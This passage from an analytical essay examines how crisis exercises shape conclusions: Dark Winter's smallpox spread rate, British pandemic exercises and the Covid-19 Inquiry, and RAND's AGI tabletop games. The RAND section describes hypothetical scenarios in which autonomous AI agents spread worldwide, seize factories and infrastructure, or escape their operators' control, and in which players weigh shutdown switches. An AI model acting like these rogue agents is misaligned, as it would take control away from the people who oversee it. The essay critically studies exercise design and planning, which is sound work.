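Cutting the transmission rate from 10 to 2 makes the fourth generation 125 times smaller, because the fivefold difference compounds over three rounds of transmission. At a rate of 10, there would be more contacts to vaccinate than there are Americans. The stockpile of 12 million doses would just cover the contacts at a rate of 3, and would cover them more than twice over at a rate of 2. A rate of 2 would also have produced only 6,000 second-generation cases, so the third turn, in which the players heard of 14,000, could not have happened as written.

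A constant rate is unrealistic in every row. If each of the original 3,000 instead infected ten people before anyone recognised smallpox, and isolation and vaccination then brought the rate down to one, each later generation would have 30,000 cases, for a total of 93,000. That would still be a national disaster, but it is about a thirty-sixth of the total in the top row, even with the designers' rate of ten applied to the period for which they had the best evidence.

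The shortage of vaccine depends less on the rate than the table implies, because health authorities have rarely vaccinated as few as 100 people per case. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, which describes a model by researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and elsewhere, found a median of 2,155 people vaccinated per case in 14 past outbreaks. At that ratio, 12 million doses would be enough for about 5,600 cases. Even with two infections per case, the total number of cases would pass 5,600 in the second generation. However, the ratio is probably inflated by small outbreaks in which a whole city sought vaccination after a handful of cases.

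Other lessons from Dark Winter hardly depend on the rate. The organisers concluded that leaders knew little about biological attacks, that hospitals had no spare capacity, and that federal and state authorities would quarrel over vaccine and quarantine. Keating told the others that he and his fellow governors would not let them turn states into "leper colonies". A much smaller outbreak would probably have produced the same quarrel. The rate of ten accounted for the scale of the outbreak, which gave the impression that only very large stocks of vaccine, or vaccination before an attack, could save the country.

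### The organisers' defence

O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, who organised the exercise, describe it in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002) as a way to examine the challenges that senior policymakers would face. They add, in a passage quoted by CIDRAP News, that their assumptions about the size of the attack and its spread "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models". According to Duffy, they also argue that Americans had little immunity, travelled a great deal and had doctors who would be slow to diagnose the disease.

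The organisers also present the figure of 3 million as a worst case, which assumed no more vaccine and no systematic containment. By their account, the experts in the exercise expected to contain the epidemic. But the slide in the script is titled "Projected Smallpox Cases", and the speaker's notes include both "We project" and a warning that the numbers were highly speculative. The script contains no forecast that containment would succeed, though someone may have made one in the discussion.

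This defence is good enough for an exercise about how leaders cope with a disaster, but not for deciding how large a disaster to prepare for, and other people soon used the number for that purpose. Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* describes Dark Winter as predicting up to 3 million infections and 1 million deaths, and omits the condition that made this a worst case.

Critics attacked the rate. J. Michael Lane, a former director of the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, told the magazine that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, most of whom had prolonged contact with them. He said patients become infectious only once symptoms appear, and by then they usually feel too ill to leave bed. He called the assumption that nobody would effectively isolate the sick "totally unrealistic". *Smallpox attack exaggerated*, a hostile Fox News opinion column, cited CDC research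 in which most outbreaks averaged fewer than two infections per case.

Defenders of a gloomier view replied that past outbreaks are a poor guide to a deliberate one. In *Rethinking Smallpox*, published in a journal section edited by Henderson, Inglesby and O'Toole, Weiss, Weiss and colleagues (2004) argued that planners should allow for a virus released as an aerosol or altered by genetic engineering. They were right about aerosols, but an aerosol release mainly affects how many people are infected at the start. It is no reason to expect each of those people to infect ten others, unless the attackers had also changed the virus.

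Several of the organisers used a different rate of spread in January 2005, when they ran Atlantic Storm, a tabletop exercise on smallpox attacks against several countries. *Navigating the Storm* (Smith, Inglesby and colleagues, 2005) describes the exercise. The assumptions published by the Center for Health Security (2022) set the spread at three infections per case at first, and later at one for every four cases. The project's director explains in Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* that they wanted conservative estimates that CDC officials would accept.

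That is a clear case of a series dropping an assumption after criticism. But the crisis remained enormous, because the new scenario began with 40,000 American cases in the first generation instead of 3,000. A designer who wants an overwhelming epidemic can get one by adjusting either the disputed number or the initial case count, and an outsider who checked only the disputed number would miss the change in the other.

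### From the exercise to the vaccination programme

Dark Winter reached policymakers. Nunn and other players testified to Congress in July 2001. The organisers made a video of the simulated outbreak and, according to Lakoff, briefed officials including Vice President Dick Cheney, Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge and leading members of Congress. Randy Larsen, one of the designers, recalls in Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter* that the White House asked for a briefing about nine days after the 11 September attacks. After watching the video, the chairman of a congressional committee asked how the players had finally controlled the disease, and his staff told him that they hadn't.

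In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a smallpox vaccination programme, starting with health workers. Scientific American reports that the plan covered up to 10.5 million volunteers and was based partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models. It adds that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had referred to Dark Winter several times.

None of this shows that the rate of ten determined the size of the programme. By then the country had experienced the 11 September attacks and that autumn's anthrax letters, and the administration was preparing for war with Iraq, which it suspected of holding biological weapons. Each of these would have strengthened the case for vaccination even without the exercise. Part of the policy also predated Dark Winter, whose script mentions an existing CDC contract for 40 million doses of vaccine. The government later sped up that contract and then added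 a far larger order. Officials also had a lower estimate available, since CDC researchers had modelled an attack with three infections per case. The exercise probably made the danger more vivid and gave officials a memorable number to quote, but no further influence is documented.

An exaggerated rate would have done harm, because the vaccine itself can kill. The players heard that perhaps one person in 5,000 would suffer a serious and possibly fatal reaction. On that estimate, vaccinating 10.5 million people would seriously harm about 2,100, even if no attack came. Lane wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers in advance, which would harm about eight, and keep the rest of the vaccine for the contacts of real patients. The number of people who came forward was much closer to Lane's figure than to the government's.

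### Winter Willow, Alice and Cygnus

British planners had reason to worry about influenza, which had caused several pandemics in the twentieth century. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that it topped the government's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The government held national rehearsals for an influenza pandemic in 2007 (Winter Willow) and over three days in October 2016 (Cygnus).

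Alice took place between the two, in February 2016, and dealt with a coronavirus rather than influenza. Health officials discussed a hypothetical outbreak in England of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a severe disease that had caused an outbreak in South Korea the year before. The report recommended comparing quarantine with self-isolation for different kinds of contacts and creating a system to collect data from those contacts, both of which became urgent in 2020.

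Cygnus began much later in its epidemic, in the seventh week, when influenza had spread widely and players had to deal with overstretched services. This was a sensible way to test hospitals, care homes and mortuaries under strain, but it gave players no chance to practise stopping the disease in the first week. The exercise therefore could not have revealed that Britain lacked the means to do so.

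Even so, the exercise's main finding was unwelcome, because it showed that the sponsor's own influenza plans were inadequate. Peters, in *Lloyd*, an article for local government readers, quotes the final report's judgement that British preparations were "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Peters also reports evidence from the Covid-19 Inquiry that the government then withheld the lessons from local councils, which would have had to apply many of them.

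The government itself was also slow to act on the lessons of Cygnus. By 2019 the work programme that followed was two years behind schedule, as The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* recounts. Officials then had to prepare for a possible no-deal Brexit, and moved people from pandemic planning to deal with shortages of medicine, food and fuel.

The most damaging assumption was in the risk assessments behind the exercises. In the 2017 National Risk Register, the worst case for pandemic influenza was half the population falling ill and up to 750,000 deaths. The worst case for any other new infectious disease was several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 deaths. Officials who accepted those figures had no reason to plan for a coronavirus outbreak on the scale of pandemic influenza. Alice involved the right family of viruses and Cygnus roughly the right scale, but neither exercise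 combined them.

Dark Winter's designers and the British planners therefore made opposite errors about spread. The Americans took a rate from the worst outbreaks on record and applied it throughout, while the British assumed that a new disease other than influenza would stay small, much as SARS and MERS had in Britain. In both cases, participants could reason well from the information they had and still prepare for the wrong thing.

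### What the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) report, by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the UK's 2011 strategy, which dealt only with influenza and focused on coping with a disease's effects instead of preventing its spread. Hallett also found that the government had not learned enough from its exercises and past outbreaks. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* notes that the National Audit Office had reached a similar view in 2021, and that Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, had said she regretted the reliance on influenza plans.

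Hallett attributed part of the failure to groupthink. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response* reports that she believed "on balance" that it was a systemic flaw. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* defines groupthink as a tendency for people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. This is looser than the usual meaning, in which members hide their doubts to preserve agreement, because it could also cover people who think alike because they have all read the same risk register.

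Some evidence also supports the stricter meaning. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024) summarises Hallett's findings that scientific advisers lacked the freedom to express different opinions, and that ministers received too narrow a range of advice and often failed to challenge it. But an adviser whose terms of reference cover only influenza needs to be asked a wider question, while one who privately fears a coronavirus and says nothing needs a safer way to dissent.

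### Whether anchoring explains the British failure

Anchoring would explain part of this history well. Officials who began with influenza and adjusted too little for other diseases would have produced much the same strategy and exercises. They would also have treated Alice as a specialised problem for health officials, with little bearing on the national plan.

A fixation on influenza does not explain the response to Cygnus. The exercise had just shown that the influenza plans were inadequate, so officials fixed on influenza should have been eager to repair them, but they left much of the work undone. Competition for staff and money is a better explanation, and the preparations for Brexit are good evidence of it. Turnover is also a better explanation. Hallett found that ministers and civil servants changed posts so often that departments lost the lessons of earlier exercises, and people who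 had never heard of a finding could not have dismissed it because it contradicted their beliefs.

Institutional responsibility may account for some of Alice's limited effect. The exercise dealt with a disease that health officials expected to contain with their own staff, so its recommendations went mostly to health bodies. National quarantine would have involved the police, schools, the Treasury and the border authorities, so no health department could have prepared for it alone, whatever its officials believed about coronaviruses. Cost would also have discouraged preparation, since a large contact-tracing system is expensive to keep ready for a disease that may not arrive.

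A bias in judgement is a more plausible explanation for the estimate of up to 100 deaths from a new disease other than influenza, because writing down a higher worst case requires almost no resources. But the officials who made the estimate also had evidence for it. Neither SARS in 2003 nor MERS afterwards had spread widely in Britain, and both were easier to contain than Covid-19 because patients seldom passed them on before they had symptoms. Their error was to assume that a third coronavirus could do no worse than these two. Mengesha and colleagues single out the failure to anticipate spread by people without symptoms.

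Anchoring on influenza and overconfidence from two lucky outbreaks would both have produced that estimate. Telling them apart would require the working papers in which officials set the figure. If officials started from the influenza scenario and asked how another disease would differ, anchoring is a fair description. If they took the largest recent outbreak and added a margin, influenza had little to do with it. On the available evidence, anchoring is a reasonable explanation for the narrowness of the plans but a poor one for the failure to carry them out, which would have hurt Britain in an influenza pandemic as well.

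### Changes since the report

Hallett recommended that Britain test a new pandemic strategy in a nationwide exercise at least every three years. The Independent reports that she also wanted people from outside government to challenge officials and guard against groupthink. She further recommended a single online archive for the whole country of all exercise reports, action plans and emergency plans.

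The UK Government says it has since made significant changes to its crisis structures. It published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025 and that autumn held Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise on such a scale since Cygnus. In 2026 it completed a National Capabilities Assessment, which, according to Mengesha and colleagues, covered all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities. For the first time, the assessment included red-teaming, in which people look for weaknesses as an opponent would.

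Assessing capabilities is a useful change, because a government can ask whether it could trace a million contacts without first choosing a disease. Regular exercises are less certain to help. Winter Willow and Cygnus were nine years apart, and a shorter interval would make the lessons harder to forget, but if every exercise starts from the same assumptions, holding one every three years will only give officials more practice with those assumptions. Changing the disease each time would not be enough either, since Alice did that in 2016 and the national strategy stayed the same. The outside experts would help most before the exercise, when the designers decide how fast the disease spreads and which week of the outbreak the exercise starts in.

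## RAND's games about crises caused by advanced AI

Critics of Dark Winter could compare how fast smallpox spread in the exercise with real outbreaks. Exercises about advanced AI can't be checked this way, because no AI system has ever seized factories and power stations around the world. Their designers have to invent both the threat and its severity. RAND, an American research institute, has run hundreds of these exercises to prepare policymakers and others for disruption caused by advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

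Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) uses the term to mean AI that equals humans in most or all domains. Other definitions stress an ability to become superhuman quickly.

A typical session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players. In the best-documented scenarios, they act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. RAND calls the sessions both games and exercises, and they are tabletop exercises in the usual sense because nobody plays an opponent. The designers write both turns beforehand, so a group that recommends attacking China in the first turn won't find out in the second how China responded.

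### A method from the 1990s

RAND used the Day After method in the early 1990s in a study for the US Air Force on how the spread of nuclear weapons should change American strategy. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises, each about a different nuclear crisis, with more than 200 participants in all. Groups of 6 to 12 people wrote a memo advising an imaginary president at each of three points. They started on the day of a critical change, such as a new nuclear power brandishing its weapons, and moved on to the day after someone had used one. Then they went back months or years, to "the day before", and considered which policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage.

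The researchers considered a two-sided game, in which a second group would play the new nuclear power. They rejected it because each game might have developed differently, making the groups hard to compare, and because running it would have distracted staff from observing the players. A fixed script solved both problems, but it left no opponent who could prove a group wrong. They also rejected a questionnaire, partly because the answers would depend too much on the wording of the questions. An exercise has much the same weakness, since someone has to word the scenario. The researchers claimed to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, but did not claim that their findings had "statistical relevance".

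Millot and colleagues reached one conclusion that favored their sponsor, the Air Force. They told it that air power was "uniquely suited" to the missions the exercises implied. The Air Staff, the service's headquarters, sent 32 of the 239 participants, the second-largest contingent after RAND's own 39. The conclusion was supported by a reasonable argument that American forces would have to fight from beyond the range of a nuclear-armed enemy's missiles. Other results were less welcome to a service that operated most kinds of nuclear weapon. Many participants thought that a large nuclear arsenal no longer made the United States safer overall.

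In 1995, at the Defense Department's request, RAND applied the method to attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a scenario about a conflict with Iran, which RAND ran six times in "evolving versions" over five months. During the exercise, the players almost always came to see the threat as more serious, and the researchers say their own views had moved the same way. The players may have changed their minds because they were learning about a new and technical subject, but they learned from material written by people who had already become alarmed, so the change is weak evidence that the threat was serious.

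During the exercise, the designers also proposed a "minimum essential information infrastructure" that would keep the country running through a sophisticated attack. Players found the idea very attractive but were not sure how to achieve it, and Molander and colleagues recommended studying whether it was feasible. The players' approval does not show that they would have thought of the idea themselves or preferred it to an alternative.

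### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the method and results in full.

In turn 1, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players and answers their questions, then the facilitator leads a discussion of objectives, options and consequences.

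Players in all four runs debated who was behind the attack, because the responses they preferred for each possible culprit were incompatible. They considered an attack by China an act of war that called for a forceful response to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. They also looked for measures that would make sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

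Turn 2 takes place a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. The agents' motives are unknown, and they do not communicate. In every run, players wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted international cooperation, including with China, in every run. The facilitator then asked them to evaluate their first advice.

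The four groups were very different:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

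Only 17 of the 50 players are listed as current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth group. The third group consisted mostly of junior analysts. Views shared by all four groups were therefore not peculiar to officials or to think-tank researchers. But RAND chose mainly people who worked on AI policy, had shown interest in it, or were recommended by other invitees or RAND's experts, so officials who thought the subject was overblown were probably less likely to take part.

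The runs were also not exact repeats. Smith and colleagues mention in a footnote that they made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action to "sharpen the discussion" in light of earlier runs, but they do not list the changes. If they rewrote an option because the first group had misunderstood it, the later runs probably improved. If they added something the first group had suggested, later groups' agreement with it would be weaker evidence.

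### Where the exercise could suggest its own conclusions

The choice of threat had the largest influence. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI because people often describe its potential size as very large, although its form is unclear. That is a fair reason to rehearse it, but many players then concluded that an effective response to a rogue AI agent might be nearly impossible, given how far the agents had spread in the scenario. Like the shortage of vaccine in Dark Winter, this difficulty came from the script, because the designers had decided how far the agents would spread and had given them one week to do it.

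The players also discussed courses of action that their imaginary staffs had supplied. In the published summary of turn 1, the government is already considering military options against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents. A later list of capabilities that players wanted has targeted shutdowns first and ways to deter opportunistic states third. Players might have thought of both unprompted, since disconnecting an infected machine is an obvious step. But players in the 1995 exercises broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubted it was possible. The supplied options are only one possible reason for this contrast, because the technology had changed a great deal in thirty years and the attacks were different.

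The facilitator has considerable power over a short discussion. Even without briefings, a two-hour session with 10 to 16 people would give each player only 7.5 to 12 minutes to speak, so the facilitator has to decide which suggestions to pursue and when to move on. RAND's facilitators are supposed to draw out the players' views, and a good one would bring in people who disagree. But the facilitator also plays the official who convened the meeting, so players may take the facilitator's questions as a sign of what matters.

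RAND designed the exercises to find out which issues players were trying to understand, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks (prepared plans for a type of crisis) someone needed to write. The last two questions presuppose that something is missing. Players could say that existing plans were good enough, but RAND did not set out to collect that answer. Players also didn't have to pay for anything. A group that had to choose between backup power systems and a laboratory for analysing hostile AI would have revealed more about its priorities than one that could ask for both.

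Selection continued after play. Notetakers recorded the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players named, along with any that the discussion "implied". RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then reviewed the notes and picked out the issues on which the players' decisions had depended. When players asked which systems the government could shut down, for example, the analysts inferred a possible need for shutdown switches and manual backups. The inference is sensible, but a reader could easily mistake the analysts' idea for a request by former cabinet officials.

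At least one of the key takeaways in the summary is stronger than the detailed findings. Smith and colleagues write there that many participants thought the country would need secure communications and backup systems. Later they explain that players in all four runs discussed backup systems, but they attribute the point about secure communications to players in only one. The overstatement is small, and the country may well need secure communications, but an official who reads only the first two pages would not notice the difference.

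### Room for disagreement

Turn 1 of the scenario leaves the attacker unknown, so a player can argue that China, terrorists or AI agents are responsible. The published account records the consequences of each view, along with disagreements the players never resolved. For instance, some wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous robots, while others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

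This freedom has limits, because anyone invited to an exercise about AGI has a reason to suspect AI before hearing the evidence. A player who blamed AI agents in turn 1 may have been guessing what the designers had in mind rather than relying on the intelligence reports.

Delayed attribution could also have revealed whether players held on to their first explanation. After discussing how to respond if China had attacked, all four groups wanted to work with China in turn 2, so there is no obvious sign that they kept suspecting it. But turn 2 confirmed that AI agents were responsible, which left no reason to suspect China, and players had already said in turn 1 that a rogue AI would require cooperation with China. A report that made AI agents more likely without settling the matter would have been a harder test, because a player could have kept the first explanation and still sounded reasonable.

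The review at the end of turn 2 allows players to say that they were wrong, which is rare in government meetings. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players criticised their own first advice or what they would have changed. Such answers would need to be read with caution, because people who have just learned that AI agents were responsible may remember suspecting them all along, and the risk analysts in the training experiment had little idea how biased they were.

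In some runs, players also considered what the country could have done before the crisis, an exercise taken from the 1990s method. In two runs, players who discussed shutdown switches during this exercise raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government turn off every delivery robot might also let a hacker do it. Players seem to have noticed such drawbacks more readily when planning calmly than when trying to stop an attack, though two runs are too few to be sure.

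### Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise

Two other scenarios about AI and China show how much depends on the players and how much on the script.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the Two Moonshots game. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on developing AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

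Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up America's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. How fast players wanted to act depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures that bypassed the government's usual procedures.

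The scenario therefore did not force players into one answer, which counts in RAND's favour, but it may not have changed many minds either. If players already held these views before the game and kept them, each may have used the same facts to recommend what they already supported, as LeMay and the CIA officers seem to have done in the SIGMA games. That would fit confirmation bias. However, people who disagree about how dangerous AGI is should give different advice, even if they all reason well. The published findings connect players' advice with their views during the exercise, but do not establish what they thought beforehand.

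In Cyber Surprise, the scenario seems to have had a stronger influence. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions that RAND held in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can find and repair weaknesses in software. American spies start losing access to Chinese networks as China fixes the flaws they relied on. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telephone networks, and Taiwan suffers serious disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China but is inconclusive. An AI system might have escaped its operators' control, or a third party might be exploiting the confusion.

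Many players wanted to escalate. They proposed sabotaging the Chinese system or using America's remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some suggested intelligence operations to obtain the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it".

The players may have anchored on China, the only country the scenario had named as having such a system. But they also had a reason to act that did not depend on who was behind the later attacks. China was closing off American access, and people who expect to lose a weapon soon may rationally want to use it while they still can. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether players became less certain of China's guilt when they heard the alternatives, and whether those who doubted it were less willing to escalate.

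The contrast with Robot Insurgency is still informative. Players in both scenarios had the same role and faced a huge cyberattack of uncertain origin. Every group wanted China's help when AI agents turned out to be the enemy, but many players wanted to sabotage China's system when the story began with a Chinese breakthrough. This resembles the result at the American port, where experts tended to favour whatever was useful in the scenario they received. If two officials each attended a different one of these exercises, they could come away with quite different ideas of what AI policy requires.

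### How far the findings agree

RAND has since published results from many more sessions. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, describe ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven games about a Chinese campaign to exploit Americans' distrust of AI, which leads to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Three reports pool games from more than one scenario. One covers 26 games on five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, and another covers 17 games held or set in Europe. The third, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), also covers 26 games, run between April 2025 and May 2026.

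Adding these numbers together could count some sessions twice. Both reports on 26 games include the Business and Civil Society scenario, and their dates overlap, so some sessions may appear in both. The European report may also share sessions with the first of them, which includes a scenario on European energy.

The main requests from the separately reported scenarios were as follows:

| Scenario | Runs | The crisis | What players asked for |
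|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | A race with China to build AGI | A way to check technical claims, and a framework for dealing with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents | Rapid analysis of AI, stronger infrastructure and a response plan |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese breakthrough in AI for cyber operations | Better intelligence on rival systems, and plans to protect infrastructure |
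| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus designed with AI | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | A Chinese influence campaign and physical attacks | Faster attribution, and coordination with states and allies |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | Mass job losses and powerful AI companies | Policies for workers, taxes that suit an AI economy, and checks on AI companies |

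Many of these requests follow directly from the crisis in the game. People who have spent two hours on a pandemic will naturally ask for disease surveillance. When players in the economic games warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining programmes could help them, they were responding to scenarios about economic disruption. The details of such results can still be useful, but the results are little help in deciding whether a government should spend more on pandemics or on mass unemployment.

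The reports' most interesting point of agreement is that governments need technical knowledge about advanced AI. In Two Moonshots, players needed to know whether a company really had AGI, and in Robot Insurgency, they wanted to study the hostile agents quickly. The economic report recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI without relying on the companies' own accounts. Players of different backgrounds ran into much the same obstacle in crises that had little else in common, which makes the finding more convincing than if it had come from a single game.

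But RAND's designers wrote all these scenarios, and several of them work by withholding technical information. Two Moonshots, for example, would end much sooner if the government could quickly test the company's claim. The agreement therefore supports the conclusion that if officials face an AI crisis without independent technical advice, they will want it badly. The designers assumed that real officials would be this poorly informed, and the exercises did not test that assumption.

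RAND's reporting method also favours agreement. Its published summaries of the pooled reports sort findings into the same categories of issues, capabilities and playbooks, and the summaries of the two 26-game reports both describe a time when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". For the economic games, notetakers filled in a standard template, a RAND-internal AI tool synthesised the findings, and people then reviewed them for accuracy and completeness. This process probably makes the treatment of 26 sets of notes more consistent, but it cannot recover an objection that a notetaker left out because the template had no place for it.

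RAND has also begun to draw bolder conclusions from the exercises. Smith and colleagues called their report "an initial view" and said that judgements about the best policies would have to wait for more runs. But RAND's 2026 report on societal warfare advises joint export controls with allies, and its 2026 report on economic effects proposes pilot schemes for shorter working weeks and universal basic income. Some of these policies may be wise. More runs give better evidence of what players favour, but no session tested the effects of a basic income.

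### RAND's purpose, funding and independence

Girven, who helps run RAND's exercises, writes that the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". Much of the criticism above would be unfair if the exercises only helped officials find gaps in their plans. But Girven also claims much more, describing the first 52 runs as "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI and saying that they reveal how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. Notes on issues, capabilities and playbooks do not measure the quality of decisions, because that would require a standard for judging them.

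The organisers already thought the government was unprepared. Jim Mitre, who directs the RAND division responsible for the exercises, worried that the United States was "not well prepared" for AGI. He said so in *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview published while the first exercises were under way. Mitre wanted to help leaders think through their choices in advance, and did not claim to know whether AGI would arrive soon. Joel Predd, who wrote a paper with Mitre on the national security problems of AGI and helped write the reports on Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, had argued for contingency plans in an earlier paper. Smith and colleagues cite that earlier paper for one of the exercises' premises, that American policy on AGI will probably develop through crises because governments can't deal with most of the problem beforehand.

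The players then reported that the country was unprepared and needed plans. They may well be right, but RAND was in effect its own sponsor. It initiated the exercises, wrote the scenarios, led the discussions and selected the findings, and its analysts were among the players. Its reports go through peer review, and two RAND colleagues reviewed Robot Insurgency. Colleagues can catch unclear reasoning and unsupported sentences, but they are less likely to notice a premise that everyone at the institute shares.

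RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency exercises from operating income and gifts. It names eight donors, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who also funds research on the dangers of AI. RAND states that its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", and there is no evidence that any donor tried to influence them. The reports on societal warfare and economic effects name no donors and credit RAND's own resources, which include unrestricted gifts and money from a long-term investment fund.

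A promise about findings does not stop donors from influencing which subjects are studied. Donors who think advanced AI is dangerous can fund a centre to study it, without suggesting a conclusion, and the centre will then produce more exercises about AI than about floods. Most charitable funding works this way, and there is nothing improper about it, but it makes the number of reports on AI crises a poor guide to how likely such crises are.

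### Use by governments

Current American officials took part in the Robot Insurgency exercises. RAND invited people from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies.

RAND Europe also developed three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Each had 15 to 20 officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the model's developer.

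The officials found it awkward to act against a company their government had supported, because that meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, the designers introduced a rival model that anyone could download, with equal abilities and few safeguards, so ministers could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials wanted both independent expert evaluations of AI and agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis. The first request matches the American exercises and came from officials of three other countries, though they too had to depend on what the developer chose to tell them.

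This shows that governments consider the exercises worth several hours of senior people's time. No law, budget or emergency plan is known to have changed because of them. Some agencies now run their own AI exercises, but that doesn't show whether they accepted RAND's conclusions.

### What the published results can show

The results are good evidence of what informed people notice when they first face a particular AI crisis. They also show that people given the same facts can offer incompatible advice. The list of responses to the Robot Insurgency attack would be useful to a government that had planned only for an attack by China.

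RAND's notes cannot show whether the exercises anchored anyone. RAND did not publish estimates that players made before the briefing, such as how likely each thought it was that AI agents were responsible. Without those estimates, we cannot tell whether a player who called for better analysis of AI in turn 2 had changed position or had held that view for years. The notes describe group discussions, so they may also omit the views of players who disagreed but kept quiet.

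There is also no comparison scenario, in which similar players face the same damage but learn in turn 2 that a state or a criminal gang caused it. Players might ask for faster attribution, backup systems and secure communications after any large cyberattack, in which case those findings would have little to do with AI. The effect of the order of events is also unknown. Robot Insurgency always begins with an unknown attacker and ends with AI agents, and Cyber Surprise begins with China. Anderson's firefighter experiment gives some reason to expect that the first explanation would continue to influence players, but an exercise with only one order cannot measure that effect.

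Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could let players attribute the attack quickly, or could be set in a country that had already protected its infrastructure. If those groups handled the crisis no better than the first four did, there would be reason to doubt that the earlier players had asked for the right capabilities. Smith and colleagues also suggest giving players ready-made playbooks to criticise. RAND would learn more from this if players could reject a playbook altogether as well as improve it.

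## Games about a race to build advanced AI

The designers of RAND's game wrote the second turn of its crisis in advance. In two other games about advanced AI, teams acting as governments and companies compete to build the technology, and one team's move can wreck another's plan. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed one of these games, Intelligence Rising. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, built the other around AI 2027, its own account of how AI might develop. Both groups study or forecast the future that the players act out, so they can build their expectations into the rules without writing an ending.

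### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) came up with the idea for the game after joining a three-person role-play in 2017. It had no fixed rules until 2019. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a session lasts about four hours and each turn covers two years, so a game often runs ten to fourteen years into the future.

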